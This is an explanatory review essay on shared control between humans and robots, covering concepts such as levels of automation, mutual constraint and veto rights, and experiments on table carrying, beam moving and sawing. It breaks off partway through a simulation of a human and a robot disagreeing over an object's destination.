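# Shared control between humans and AI as mutual constraint

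## Giving up some choices to gain others

In shared control, a human and a machine act on the same task at the same time. Engineers have built it into cars, surgical robots and wheelchairs that respond to brain signals, and people in robotics, psychology and ergonomics study it under half a dozen overlapping names. The same logic applies when two people carry a table that is too bulky for one. Neither can walk at their own pace, stop without warning or turn left while the other turns right, but together they can get the table through the door.

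*Towards A Multidimensional Perspective on Shared Autonomy* (Schilling, Kopp and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of two people carrying furniture. Together they can lift about as much as the two could lift separately. They can also steer the piece where it has to go, which even a person strong enough to carry it alone might be unable to do. But each carrier loses some of the ways they could move alone. The paper draws the general rule that partners who act autonomously on one task must each give up some freedom, and that each can then do things they couldn't do before. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so the rule should be judged by how well it sorts real cases.

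Engineers use the term "degree of freedom" for an independent direction in which something can move or be pushed. A rigid table has six, because it can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. Schilling and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a choice that a partner can still make, such as which side of a path to walk on. A constraint is anything that removes such choices, whether a force, a rule, a commitment, or what the other partner has just done.

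In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) define control as influencing a situation strongly enough that it develops towards one's own preferences or stays within them. If a small wagon replaces one of the table's carriers, it bears the load but doesn't steer, so they would call this assistance. If the wagon becomes a robot that senses its surroundings and tries to keep the table clear of obstacles, they call it shared control. Two partners can both have this influence over one table, even if their preferences differ.

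### Four ways to divide a task

Much of the vocabulary of shared control comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of these vehicles and their mechanical arms. It distinguished sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. Sheridan and a colleague, William Ferrell, had already described supervisory control in 1967.

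In the table example, the other mover could be a robot. Under shared control, the person and the robot both hold the table and push. Under traded control, they take turns, so only one of them is in control at any moment. For example, the person might wheel the table down the corridor and the robot might take over at the lift. Under supervisory control, the robot moves the table while the person chooses the room, watches, and can step in. Under collaborative control, they work as a team in which either may take the initiative, so the robot might propose taking the legs off first.

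The boundaries between these kinds of control are not settled. Flemisch and colleagues treat supervisory control as a special form of traded control, because the supervisor perceives and thinks without acting, then takes over when something looks dangerous. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly than most. It requires human and robot to interact within one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. Read strictly, this definition excludes the bulky table, although the paper does count exoskeletons and other machines that take people past their physical limits. The definition fits driving, where human and car can each steer, better than it fits lifting.

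Abbink and colleagues think trading control may be preferable to sharing it when the machine can recognise in good time every situation that needs a person, because the person can then safely attend to something else. They expect sharing to be safest when conditions can shift quickly beyond what the designers planned for, since a person already working on the task does not have to re-engage with it. In 2018 they acknowledged that solid evidence for this advantage over trading was missing, because researchers, including themselves, had mostly compared shared control with manual control, which it tends to outperform.

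### The single scale

Engineers have usually placed these arrangements on a spectrum from teleoperation, in which a person directly operates a remote machine, to full autonomy. "Shared autonomy" traditionally refers to the range between them, where a machine handles the details of a job on its own and control passes to the user when the machine can't deal with a situation.

Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints them in the condensed form that most later work has used. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and must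 then inform the human. At level 8 it acts and informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

The title of the original table of levels limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The table ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and arrows between them. Later authors dropped the columns and applied the level numbers to whole jobs. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

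Johnson and colleagues find six faults in the condensed version, some of which bear directly on joint work. The levels do not run reliably from less autonomy to more. A computer that only collects options ranks below one that selects among them, but it may hold more power if the human has no other way to learn the options, because it filters the list. Autonomy also depends on how one defines the task. In the Urban Challenge, a driverless car contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, the vehicles were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone to a shop for groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not cope with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous in the contest but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. The scale also puts in sequence things that partners do at the same time. Level 6 in its fuller wording has the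 computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop an action, which presupposes that the human is watching throughout, and the scheme includes no function for stopping anything.

Schilling and colleagues object for a different reason: a single scale can only show control passing back and forth between human and machine, and the machine remains an intelligent tool that spares its user some detail. This works tolerably until control becomes collaborative, with both partners free at the same time in different respects. For example, a robot may choose how to grip a table while the person chooses where it goes, and the robot may then favor a particular route. No single position on the scale describes this arrangement, and even if one did, it would be out of date as soon as the partners renegotiated their roles.

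### Intentions, strategies and means

Instead of the line, they use three levels of autonomy from a 2014 German study by Bruno Gransche and colleagues, in which each choice narrows the ones below it. Autonomy over intentions is the freedom to choose one's purpose in a situation, such as emptying a room to paint it. Autonomy over strategies is the freedom to decide how to pursue that purpose, such as by taking the table out on its side before the chairs. Autonomy over means is the freedom to select the action that serves an immediate goal, such as where to put one's hands when lifting the table.

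Familiar arrangements differ in which levels the person controls. In teleoperation the person controls all three, including the selection of means. In the usual semi-autonomous system the person settles the plan and the machine selects the means, though designers can also let the machine make its own plans. In collaborative control the person's intentions guide the work, but the machine must have enough freedom over means to relieve the person of part of the task. A robot that sought approval for the position of every finger would not do this. The two must also coordinate on strategy, the level between intentions and means, in terms that both can represent.

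In a joint task, the partners share a set of choices, so each partner's decisions change what remains for the other. When two people carry something together, for example, one can't plan if the other keeps every option open until the last moment. Leaving a partner some autonomy therefore means limiting one's own choices. In exchange, the partner contributes its own abilities and options, so each has more ways to act and can reach more goals. Schilling and colleagues therefore redefine shared autonomy as a setting in which agents mediate constraints between them to achieve their goals.

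Partners working on one task constrain each other almost by definition. The rule's other claim, that each partner also gains choices, is empirical and can be false, because a clumsy partner takes choices away without adding any.

Partners also have to communicate their constraints to each other. An autonomous partner is by nature somewhat unpredictable, and Schilling and colleagues use entropy, a term from information theory, for the uncertainty about what it will do next. Action entropy is one bit for someone who goes left or right with equal probability and zero for someone who always goes left. To coordinate, partners must manage their own entropy by telling each other things or making visible commitments. Saying "I'm going left" removes an option from the speaker and gives the listener something to rely on. When partners carry a table, much of this communication is haptic, meaning it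 travels by touch and force, and the same pushes and pulls help them settle how to share the effort. Flemisch and colleagues point out that partners have no direct access to each other's thinking and must usually go by what they see and feel the other do. Each partner's intention therefore has to reach the other, and the response has to come back, in what engineers call a communication loop.

### Two walkers, a child and a robot

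Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, though not quickly. Schilling and colleagues imagine two walkers who pass each other every morning in a narrow lane. Neither can sense the other, and they avoid a collision only if they take opposite sides. At first each picks a side at random with even odds, so they collide on half the mornings. After one collision, each decides to keep to the other side from then on. Both then walk on the same side and collide every day, so two fixed rules that are each sensible on their own do worse than random choice.

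They get out of it when at least one of them reintroduces some randomness. If one walker keeps to the same side and the other tosses a coin each morning, they have an even chance of passing cleanly on any given day, so it takes two mornings on average. The odds are the same if both toss coins. After the first clear passage, each sticks to the side they were on. Without negotiating, they have reached a bargain in which each gives up half the lane and walks freely along the other half. But if one walker insists on the shady side whenever the sun is burning and the other doesn't care about the sun, the successful pattern has to change with the weather, and the walker with no preference must adapt.

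Trial and error suits a lane where failure causes only a bruise. Robots cannot risk many collisions, and Schilling and colleagues accept that most real partners must find a working pattern within a few encounters. Learning by observation is too slow for that, so the partners need some form of negotiation, which must continue as their roles change.

They illustrate this with a child and a robot tidying a room. The child leads by deciding which things go into which boxes, and the robot follows, choosing only the means of carrying out the child's strategy. As this division of roles settles, the two need to communicate less. Later, the robot suggests a different order, or different places for some of the objects. This breaks the settled pattern, and the two start to communicate more again. The robot has moved from the level of means to the level of strategy, and the child may adopt its proposal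 or discuss and refine it. Along the way, each learns what the other can do, which changes what they can sensibly attempt together.

The robot's suggestion means the child loses sole control over a choice that is now open to discussion, but it may also lead to a better way to sort the toys. The intention stays the same, since neither partner questions that the room should be tidy. The example leaves out the awkward case in which the child refuses and the robot's planning still favours the other order.

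### Measuring what a team gains

Whether a partnership gives back more than it takes is open to measurement, at least in principle. Schilling and colleagues propose a tournament. Two agents first do a task in parallel and in isolation. A team then does it under identical conditions, except that its members may combine their choices and abilities. The "team gain" is the difference between the scores:

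team gain = score together − score apart

Working together on the bulky table is a clear gain, because two people can move it together but not separately. For a stack of chairs, working together could well be a net loss, because two people who ignore each other lose no time to waiting and talking. The authors expect that the best team performance will require partners to sacrifice autonomy in some tasks, and will come from each keeping an intermediate amount in others.

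A little evidence suggests that the chairs are a common case. *Shared Autonomy*, an editorial by Schilling, Burgard and colleagues (2019), describes a user study by Schulz and colleagues in which a person and a robot built a given design out of blocks. The tasks varied in whether the partners acted independently or jointly and in whether the order of steps mattered. The work was more efficient when the robot acted mostly autonomously, and people preferred this. This is only one study with blocks, but it is evidence against the assumption that closer interaction is good in itself.

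One limitation of the test is that it scores the pair as a whole, so a team can do very well even when one member's wishes have no influence. Schilling and colleagues mention many other possible measures, including failure rates, negotiation time, how well the partners anticipate each other, and the user's satisfaction or fatigue. Satisfaction comes closest to measuring whether a person has lost their say, but a satisfied user may have lost it without noticing.

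### Interference, promises and permissions

The idea that partners constrain each other predates 2016. The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc and his collaborators treated cooperation as the management of interference. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* takes a two-part definition of cooperation from psychologists' work. First, each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other, for instance over goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to detect and process such interference to make the other's activities easier. The walkers in the lane meet the first condition but not really the second, since each is only trying to avoid a bruise, so by this definition they coordinate without cooperating. The child and the robot do cooperate. *Shared autonomy* as Schilling's group defines it doesn't require agents to help each other, but that requirement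 is useful for judging whether a machine works with its user or merely alongside. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* later develops Hoc's 2001 framework and applies it to automation in cars.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) emphasize commitment in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They argue that joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to take part and do one's share of the coordinating. In an example they adapt, Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way, so Alice, who does, agrees to let him follow her. She now has to drive more slowly, stay behind traffic she would otherwise pass, and give up a shorter but more complicated route. Alice has relaxed her own short-term goals so that the convoy can stay together. The compact also obliges each driver to tell the other before leaving the convoy. Otherwise, Bob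 may see Alice turn down one side street after another, conclude that she is lost and drop out, while she circles back to look for him.

Only a promise keeps Alice from accelerating away, so the duty to give notice is important. Machines have often failed to meet it. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing it. The crew can remain unaware of the trouble until the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues judged that no automation of the time, or on the horizon, could enter fully into the compacts that people make with each other. They hoped for restricted versions, in which a machine might be a team member in the way a young child or a novice can be. Their judgment was about the machines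 of 2004, but the duty to give notice still applies.

In 2003, Jeffrey Bradshaw, a co-author of both papers, and his colleagues drew another distinction, between the actions an agent can perform and the actions it may perform. Schilling and colleagues borrow his way of picturing an agent's options as a space but admit that their diagrams drop this distinction. Johnson and colleagues, Bradshaw among them, trace it to two everyday senses of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, such as a Roomba's ability to vacuum a room without assistance, and the other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. The distinction is worth keeping because a partner at the other end of the table enlarges what one can do, whereas a rule narrows only what one may do. A robot strong enough to pull the table out of someone's hands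 can still be under orders not to.

Johnson and colleagues had also come close to the rule of mutual concession five years before Schilling's group stated it in 2016. They described joint work as reciprocal and mutually constraining, and wrote that participants give up some individual autonomy for the group's goals. Schilling's group also emphasized what each partner gains in return and identified the levels at which to look for those gains.

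### Layers of cooperation

Flemisch and colleagues also sort joint work into layers, using the table as their example. The two carriers work at the operational layer, where a push has an immediate effect. A third person in the room who calls out "turn around" or "you first" works at the tactical layer, guiding the next manoeuvre without touching anything. Any earlier discussion of why the table should go to a bus and how to get it there would belong to the strategic layer. Shared control in the ordinary sense belongs to the operational layer. Flemisch and colleagues compare it to the tip of a spear whose shaft human and machine hold together. The tip meets the world, and the tactical and strategic layers are behind it.

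Their remaining layer concerns the cooperation itself and cuts across the other three. "Shall I lead?" belongs to this layer because it is about the partners' roles, not the table or the door. When the robot in the untidy room proposes a new order for the toys, it is working on strategy. If it asked to choose the order from now on, it would be negotiating roles. The child might reasonably accept the new order but refuse to let the robot choose from then on.

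The strategic layer is not quite the top level in Gransche's scheme, because a navigation system can plan a whole route, which is strategic work, without choosing a purpose of its own. The layers help most with mixed arrangements, in which partners share control on one layer and trade it on another. A person and a robot might both steer the table throughout, while the person decides the route on one floor and the robot decides it on the next. The layers also cover sharing that is barely cooperative. Two people who pull the same table toward different doors share control of it, but they work against each other, which is a control conflict.

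### Who has the last word

Friends who want to use different doors can argue as equals, but a person whose robot prefers the other door usually expects to prevail. That expectation is reasonable because people bear the consequences of what the robot does, and the standard of meaningful human control requires that someone be able to answer for it. Schilling and colleagues give the expectation no special place in their account, which begins "devoid of any subordinative hierarchy" between robot and human.

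They reply that hierarchy is an additional structure that can be added to the basic picture in several ways. It might be a rigid chain of command, a pattern of leading and following that depends on context, with the more experienced partner in front, or something more fluid that the partners learn as they go. This is fair as a point about description. A theory that built human command into its definitions could not describe the tidying robot when it proposes a better order, and could not easily describe two human carriers either. An earlier paper, *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, also treats hierarchy as one option among others, setting a vertical, hierarchical structure beside a horizontal one.

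The reply gives designers little practical guidance. It establishes that a designer can give someone the final say, but leaves open who should have it, at which level, and what happens in the seconds when the partners' wishes conflict. The paper's examples are also less neutral than its theory. In its account of collaborative control, the user's intentions guide the system, and in its richest scenario the system again receives its intentions from above. The robot can influence the strategy and the means, but never the goal. This is a hierarchy, and probably the one most people would want, but the paper builds it into its examples without arguing for it.

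Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask that designs let people, from the beginning, see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Abbink and colleagues turn this into the rule that, in a conflict, the robot should ensure that the human has the time and ability to influence its actions. A wheelchair that chooses its own manoeuvres from the rider's brain signals must therefore announce each choice early enough for the rider to overrule it.

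The old ten-level scale, whatever its faults, did keep track of this. At level 5 the human approves an action before it happens, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the human hears about it afterwards. Anyone who replaces the scale with a richer picture of partnership still has to include that information, and also has to ask whether the time for a veto is long enough for a person to use.

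## Carrying a table with a robot

When a person and a robot push the same table, both push continuously and each immediately feels what the other does, so the person has no time to approve or veto each move. Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012), in *The role of roles*, worked out how two such partners can divide the effort, then built a robot that changes its share during the task. Their table weighed 44 kilograms and rolled on ball casters. The person held a handle on one side, and a human-sized robot on a wheeled base gripped a plate on the other. They could communicate only through the forces they put on the table.

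### Four forces for three motions

A table on a flat floor has three degrees of freedom. It can move lengthwise (along the line joining the two partners), move sideways, and turn. Mörtl and colleagues leave wrist twisting out of their analysis because it is so awkward with a bulky object. Each partner then has two useful forces, one lengthwise and one sideways, so together they have four forces for three motions.

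The spare force is lengthwise. Either partner could move the table that way alone, so only the sum of their pushes matters and they can split it as they like. They can't split the sideways forces freely, because the sum of those forces moves the table sideways and the difference turns it. Suppose each partner stands a distance d from the table's centre, and the table needs a sideways force F and a turning moment T. One partner must then supply (F + T/d)/2 and the other (F − T/d)/2, so each depends on the other for steering, however strong either of them is.

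For any number of partners and any rigid object, the same reasoning takes this form:

w = G u

u = G⁺w + λn

The vector u lists the forces that the partners apply, and w is the total force and turning moment that the object needs. The matrix G, which depends on where the partners hold the object, converts u into w. Many values of u produce the same w, and the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse G⁺ gives the one with the smallest forces overall. For the table, n is a pair of equal and opposite lengthwise forces, which cancel and cause no motion. The number λ can therefore take any value, and changing it shifts work from one partner to the other without changing how the table moves. Engineers call a direction like n a redundant degree of freedom.

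### Dividing the push

Mörtl and colleagues replace λ with a more convenient number, α, which describes the robot's role. If the table needs 40 newtons lengthwise, an equal split gives each partner 20. For other splits, the human supplies 20(1 − α) and the robot 20(1 + α), which always add up to 40.

| α | Human's push | Robot's push | Role of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 N | 0 N | minimum effort |
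| 0 | 20 N | 20 N | equal effort |
| 1 | 0 N | 40 N | maximum effort |
| 1.5 | −10 N | 50 N | pushes against the human |

When α is between −1 and 1, neither partner works against the other. Above 1, the human's share becomes negative. At 1.5, the robot pushes with 50 newtons, and the human has to hold back with 10 to keep the table at the planned speed. The table still receives a net 40 newtons, but the extra 10 on each side only squeeze or stretch it. Below −1, the roles are reversed. Mörtl and colleagues therefore keep α between −1 and 1.

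The robot controls only the force it applies itself. It calculates the force needed to follow its planned path at its planned speed, then applies its share. The formula gives the share the human would have to add to keep the table on that plan, but the person can push harder, push less, or pull the other way.

### How the robot changes its role

*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2025 review, distinguishes two ways of allocating roles during a task. One assigns whole jobs to the human or the robot. The other, which the table robot uses, adjusts the balance of control from moment to moment while the human and robot are in physical contact.

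To adjust its role, the robot needs to know what the person is doing. It knows the table's mass and friction, so it can work out from the table's motion how much force is acting in total. It then subtracts its own force, and what remains must come from the person. If this force points in the direction that the plan calls for, the robot counts it as agreement and α rises. If the person applies no force, the robot counts that as agreement too. If the force points the other way, α falls. In the experiment, the rates were as follows:

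- With an opposing force of f newtons, α falls by 0.04 × f per second.
- With an agreeing force of f newtons, where f is at least 10, α rises by 0.02 × f per second.
- With a weaker agreeing force, or none, α rises by 0.2 per second.

The robot starts at α = −1, its minimum effort. If the person stays passive, it reaches maximum effort after ten seconds. If the person then pulls back steadily with 20 newtons, it returns to minimum effort in two and a half seconds. With 2 newtons, this takes 25 seconds, and any opposing force below 5 newtons lowers α more slowly than passivity raises it. The person has a veto, as at level 6 of the old ten-level scale, but exercises it by pulling on the table.

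Mörtl and colleagues compared this continuous rule with two alternatives. In the constant version, α stays at 0. The table moves at the planned speed if the person matches the robot's push, and pulling back equally hard cancels that push. In the discrete version, the robot has only three roles, with α at −1, 0 or 1. A hidden running score rises by 0.2 per second during agreement and falls by 2 per second during disagreement, however hard the person pulls. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot moves to the next role within half a second. The thresholds for moving up and down differ, so the robot doesn't switch rapidly back and forth between two roles. The researchers hoped people would find a few distinct roles easier to understand than a sliding scale.

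### What happened in the laboratory

Eighteen people, aged 19 to 44, moved the table with the robot around a cluttered area of about eight metres by eight. Each trip went through four marked parking positions and back to the start. Participants used only their right hand and could not talk. Each person made three trips with each of the three versions, in varying order. The researchers measured the time, the forces, the mechanical work and the disagreement, which they calculated by adding up over time the force the partners wasted pulling or pushing against each other. After each version, participants answered 20 questions on a seven-point scale that rated 14 points such as effort, comfort, trust and control.

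The continuous version did best on most physical measures. People finished faster with it than with either alternative, applied less force and did less work, while the robot spent most of its time near maximum effort. The discrete version was no faster than the constant one, and people did the most work with it, even though the robot also worked harder than in the constant version. Mörtl and colleagues saw people speeding up and slowing down as they adjusted to the robot's changes of role, which may account for the time and effort.

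The versions ranked differently on disagreement, with partners pulling against each other less in the discrete version than in the other two, which did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people in the discrete version could tell which role the robot was in, so they had less need to test it with small pushes and pulls. If so, people in the other versions were using some of the "wasted" force to communicate.

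Mörtl and colleagues conclude that the continuous version was objectively superior but that people preferred the constant role. The evidence for that preference is weaker. *Haptic Role Allocation and Intention Negotiation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kucukyilmaz, 2013), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, gives the full statistical comparisons, and none of the 14 ratings differs significantly between the constant and continuous versions. The clear complaints were about the discrete version, which people found more physically demanding and less comfortable than either of the others. They also rated it less predictable than the constant version, though the result was borderline (p = 0.050). With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest preference for the constant role over the continuous one, but it did not establish one. The thesis concludes more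 cautiously that people accept changes of role only if these are smooth and transparent.

People felt more in control of the table in the discrete version than in the continuous one, although the work was harder and less comfortable. Mörtl and colleagues think that people who couldn't anticipate the robot pushed and pulled more assertively, and so felt more in control. A feeling of control may therefore partly reflect how hard someone has to work to get their way.

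The researchers suggest the continuous version for people who want to finish the job quickly and with little effort, and the constant version for elderly people or children, whose comfort and trust may matter most. They favour the discrete version for training, because a learner who lets the robot do nearly everything learns little about the task.

### Leaders and followers among people

The robot's roles came from its designers, but people who work together often develop roles without instruction. In *Role specialization enables superior task performance by human dyads than individuals*, Takai, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such roles make two people perform better than one. In many earlier experiments, a pair used two arms and an individual used only one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had each member of a pair use one arm and each individual use both.

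The task was to move a virtual beam forward to a target while keeping it level. The participants held two robotic handles that let them feel the simulated forces, and a screen showed the beam as a plain line. The beam had a hidden pivot in one of two positions. In the symmetric design, the pivot was at the centre, so both hands had equal leverage in opposite directions. In the asymmetric design, it was far off to the left, nine metres from the left handle and ten from the right. The pairs did not know that they were working together. A board hid them from each other, they wore headphones, and the experimenter told them they were doing separate experiments.

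| | Asymmetric beam | Symmetric beam |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, pairs | about 95% | about 51% |
| Successful trials, individuals | about 92% | about 84% |

On the asymmetric beam, the partner with the shorter lever came to lead, moving ahead of the other and using more force. This lead grew with practice. Pairs tilted the beam less than individuals did in the last five successful trials, but not in the first five. They were not significantly faster and did not need fewer attempts. On the symmetric beam, no consistent roles emerged, and pairs tilted the beam more than individuals throughout. They also needed more attempts to reach the required 40 successes.

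Takai and colleagues conclude that pairs outperform individuals only if they take on different roles. In support of this, the beam became steadier as the distance between leader and follower grew. For pairs on the asymmetric beam, this distance accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in tilt, compared with about 1 per cent on the symmetric one. In simulations, partners could succeed on either beam with or without a leader, so the mechanics did not require anyone to take on a role.

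The experiment varied the beam rather than the roles themselves, and the symmetric beam was harder for everyone, which could account for some of the difference. Takai and colleagues reply that it was only a little harder for individuals, whose success rate fell by about 8 points, compared with about 44 for pairs. This shows that symmetry is a particular problem for pairs, who must match each other's timing despite delays in sensing and reacting, but not that missing roles are the whole problem. Individuals on the asymmetric beam also developed a leading hand, with an even closer link between the lead and the tilt, so roles alone can't explain why pairs still did better on that beam. The researchers suggest that pairs also benefit because each person can concentrate on one hand. The study was small, with seven or eight pairs depending on the analysis.

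Their earlier experiment, *Learning acquisition of consistent leader–follower relationships depends on implicit haptic interactions* (Takai, Fu and colleagues, 2023), gives better evidence about how the roles arise. In it, 24 pairs moved the asymmetric beam ten centimetres in one to two seconds without tilting it more than 1.15 degrees. One third of the pairs felt strong forces from the beam, one third felt weaker forces, and one third felt none and had only the screen to go by. A consistent leader emerged only among pairs who could feel the forces, and the beam became significantly steadier only among those who felt them strongly. People who did not know they had a partner still settled into complementary roles, as long as they could communicate through touch.

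As these pairs improved, the leader pushed forward harder and the follower increasingly pulled back. Mörtl and colleagues' robot would classify this as disagreement, which their limits on α are meant to prevent. Pulling against each other took energy, but the beam was also steadier. Opposing forces are therefore not always a harmful control conflict. Two people carrying a full tray may also pull slightly against each other to keep it steady.

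Touch doesn't always increase the difference between leader and follower. In *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement*, a study of pairs who tilted a board together, the leaders made about 70 per cent of the movement. Their share seemed to shrink slightly when the partners could feel each other's forces, though this was only a trend. Feeling each other's forces may help partners find the division that suits the task, which is sometimes a more equal one.

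People can also work well with a partner they don't like. *Evolving Dyadic Strategies for a Cooperative Physical Task* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which pairs turned a crank from opposite ends. The pairs specialised and did better than individuals, yet most participants described their partner as a hindrance. Each could feel the other's resistance but couldn't directly observe how well they would have done alone.

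### Sawing with a robot that switches roles

*The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration* (Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people do when a robot's role changes suddenly. Sixteen people, aged 24 to 30, each held one end of a saw while a robot arm held the other. In human-leader mode, the person moved the saw back and forth and the robot only steadied it. In human-follower mode, the robot moved the saw and the person steadied it. In reciprocal mode, they took turns pulling, as two people do with a long saw.

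In the reciprocal mode, sensors on the shoulder measured how strongly the person was tensing opposing muscles. The robot became more compliant as this tension rose and stiffer as it fell. It therefore led while the person was relaxed, and the person could depart from its movement by stiffening their arm.

Each session had six trials. In each trial, a metronome set the pace, and the robot worked in one mode for about two minutes before switching to another. Participants knew that the robot would switch, but not when or to which mode. The researchers counted how many strokes (full back-and-forth movements) people needed before their performance levelled off.

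| Switch | Strokes needed to settle |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal to human leader | 7 |
| Human follower to human leader | 10 |
| Human follower to reciprocal | 10 |
| Human leader to reciprocal | 13 |
| Human leader to human follower | 14 |
| Reciprocal to human follower | 17 |

People settled fastest when they had to lead, even though leading took the most effort. Vianello and colleagues suspect that tiring work gives people a stronger reason to find an efficient way of moving, and that leaders don't have to work around the robot's limitations. But in the first few strokes after switching from following to leading, people made shorter movements than after the opposite switch. They seemed slow to take over when the robot stopped leading.

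The researchers also conclude that the previous role still influences people after they have settled. Their evidence is thin, because the significant differences they report at that stage are all between trials that ended in different modes, so the current mode could explain them. The early effect is better supported, since the smoothness of people's first strokes as leaders depended on whether they had just been following or sawing reciprocally.

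The participants liked leading least. On a standard scale of usefulness and satisfaction, they rated the reciprocal mode only slightly higher than the follower mode. They found the reciprocal mode more engaging than following and less boring than leading. They also tended to think the collaboration improved when they switched out of leading and got worse when they switched into it.

### Is it predictability that people want?

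Mörtl and colleagues suggest that people favoured a robot whose role stayed the same because changes of role made its behaviour more complex. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people dislike abrupt changes they can't foresee. A fixed role is the safest choice for a designer if people simply want a predictable partner.

In the table study, the continuous robot changed its role throughout the trip, yet people rated it about as predictable as the constant one. They rated only the discrete robot noticeably less predictable, even though its roles were the easiest to recognise, so recognising a role is evidently different from knowing when it will change. Low predictability may explain people's discomfort with the discrete robot, but so may effort, because this robot also made them work hardest.

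The sawing study is even harder to reconcile with a general preference for fixed roles. Leading and following were both fixed roles, but people ranked leading last and following near the top, largely because leading took more physical effort. The reciprocal robot changed its behaviour within every stroke, but in a regular rhythm and in response to the person's muscles. That may have made it easy to anticipate, although Vianello and colleagues did not ask participants about predictability.

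The effect of a fixed role also depends on which part of the task it takes from the person. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a robot-held tool to smooth damage from a simulated surface. The researchers divided the work in four fixed ways, according to who positioned the tool and who pressed it down. On a scale from 1 to 21, people's median rating of their own autonomy was 20.5 when they did both, 18.5 when the robot took over the pressing, and 6.5 when it took over the positioning. People preferred positioning the tool while the robot pressed to doing both themselves, and they were least satisfied when the robot positioned and they pressed. All four arrangements were equally fixed, so fixedness can't explain these differences. Mol and colleagues think that choosing where to work feels like directing the task, while pressing feels like adjusting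 its intensity.

This may help to explain why the constant and continuous table robots received such similar ratings. Neither changed the route, and the continuous robot varied only its share of the pushing. People gave up control over force, which they hardly missed in the smoothing task.

If surprise is the problem, a robot could also keep changing roles but announce its current one. Kucukyilmaz tested this with a computer game in which a person and a program tilted a board together to roll a ball to its targets. Players found the game easier, more comfortable and more enjoyable when role changes came with signals, including icons that showed the current roles. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people assemble puzzle figures beside a robot and tell it their preferences in ordinary language. The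 experiment compares this with a system that assigns every step, and participants report whether they could predict the robot's next action and whether they enjoyed influencing the roles.

To isolate predictability, an experiment would have to compare role changes that people can foresee with identical ones they cannot, while keeping physical effort the same. None of the table, beam or saw experiments did this.

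### The path was already settled

In all these physical tasks, the partners had the same goal from the start. The people on the virtual beam had matching targets, and the saw could only go back and forth. Before the table trials, Mörtl and colleagues showed participants the parking positions and arranged the obstacles so that only one route was possible. The partners could still disagree about speed and effort, but hardly about where to go.

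The table robot's rule defines agreement as a push in the direction the robot's own plan requires, so it doesn't distinguish between reasons for pulling back. The person may be tired, may have seen a child in the way, or may want to take the table round the other side of a pillar. In the first two cases the robot responds sensibly, since it stops pushing and lets the person set the pace. In the third, easing off is not enough, because α affects only the lengthwise push and the robot keeps steering towards its planned path. Its controller sets a correction of 200 newtons per metre of deviation, or 20 newtons when the table is 10 centimetres to one side of the path, and the robot still supplies its share of that at minimum effort.

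A person who pulls firmly enough can therefore set the speed, but the robot's plan still determines the route. That was reasonable in a room with only one way through. When a person and a robot disagree about the destination, the robot needs some way to recognise that its plan is in dispute, and it can't learn that from a single number for sharing effort.

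## Disagreeing with a robot about the destination

The table robot eased off when a person pulled against it, but it kept steering along its own route. That works badly when the person wants the table somewhere else, because the person and the robot then move it toward different places, and it may end up in neither.

A made-up example with two springs shows the problem. A person and a robot hold a crate on a slippery floor, and each pulls it toward a chosen point, harder the further away it is. The person pulls toward 0 metres with 100 newtons per metre of distance. The robot pulls toward 0.4 metres with 300 newtons per metre. The crate stops at the position x where the pulls cancel:

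100x = 300(0.4 − x), so x = 0.3 m

When a person and a robot pull a crate towards different destinations, it can come to rest with each pulling at 30 newtons in opposite directions. If the person then pulls three times as hard for each metre between the crate and their destination, the crate shifts to 0.2 metres, and each partner pulls with 60 newtons. The extra strength moves the crate closer to the person's destination but increases the strain on both partners. The strain disappears only if one partner stops pulling or the two destinations become the same.

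### A tug-of-war that neither side can leave

Schneider, Varga and Hohmann (2025), in *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, simulated a larger version of this dispute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A human and a robot arm position a 100-kilogram object. The arm bears the weight, and both push the object horizontally. It starts at (2, 4), in metres. The human's destination is (5, 10) and the robot's is (10, 8), so the destinations are five metres apart in one direction and two in the other.

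In the model, each partner chooses its pushes to keep a cost as low as possible. For one direction, and leaving out a very small penalty on speed, the costs are:

human's cost = sum of 500(p − h)² + 0.8Fₕ² + 0.3Fᵣ²

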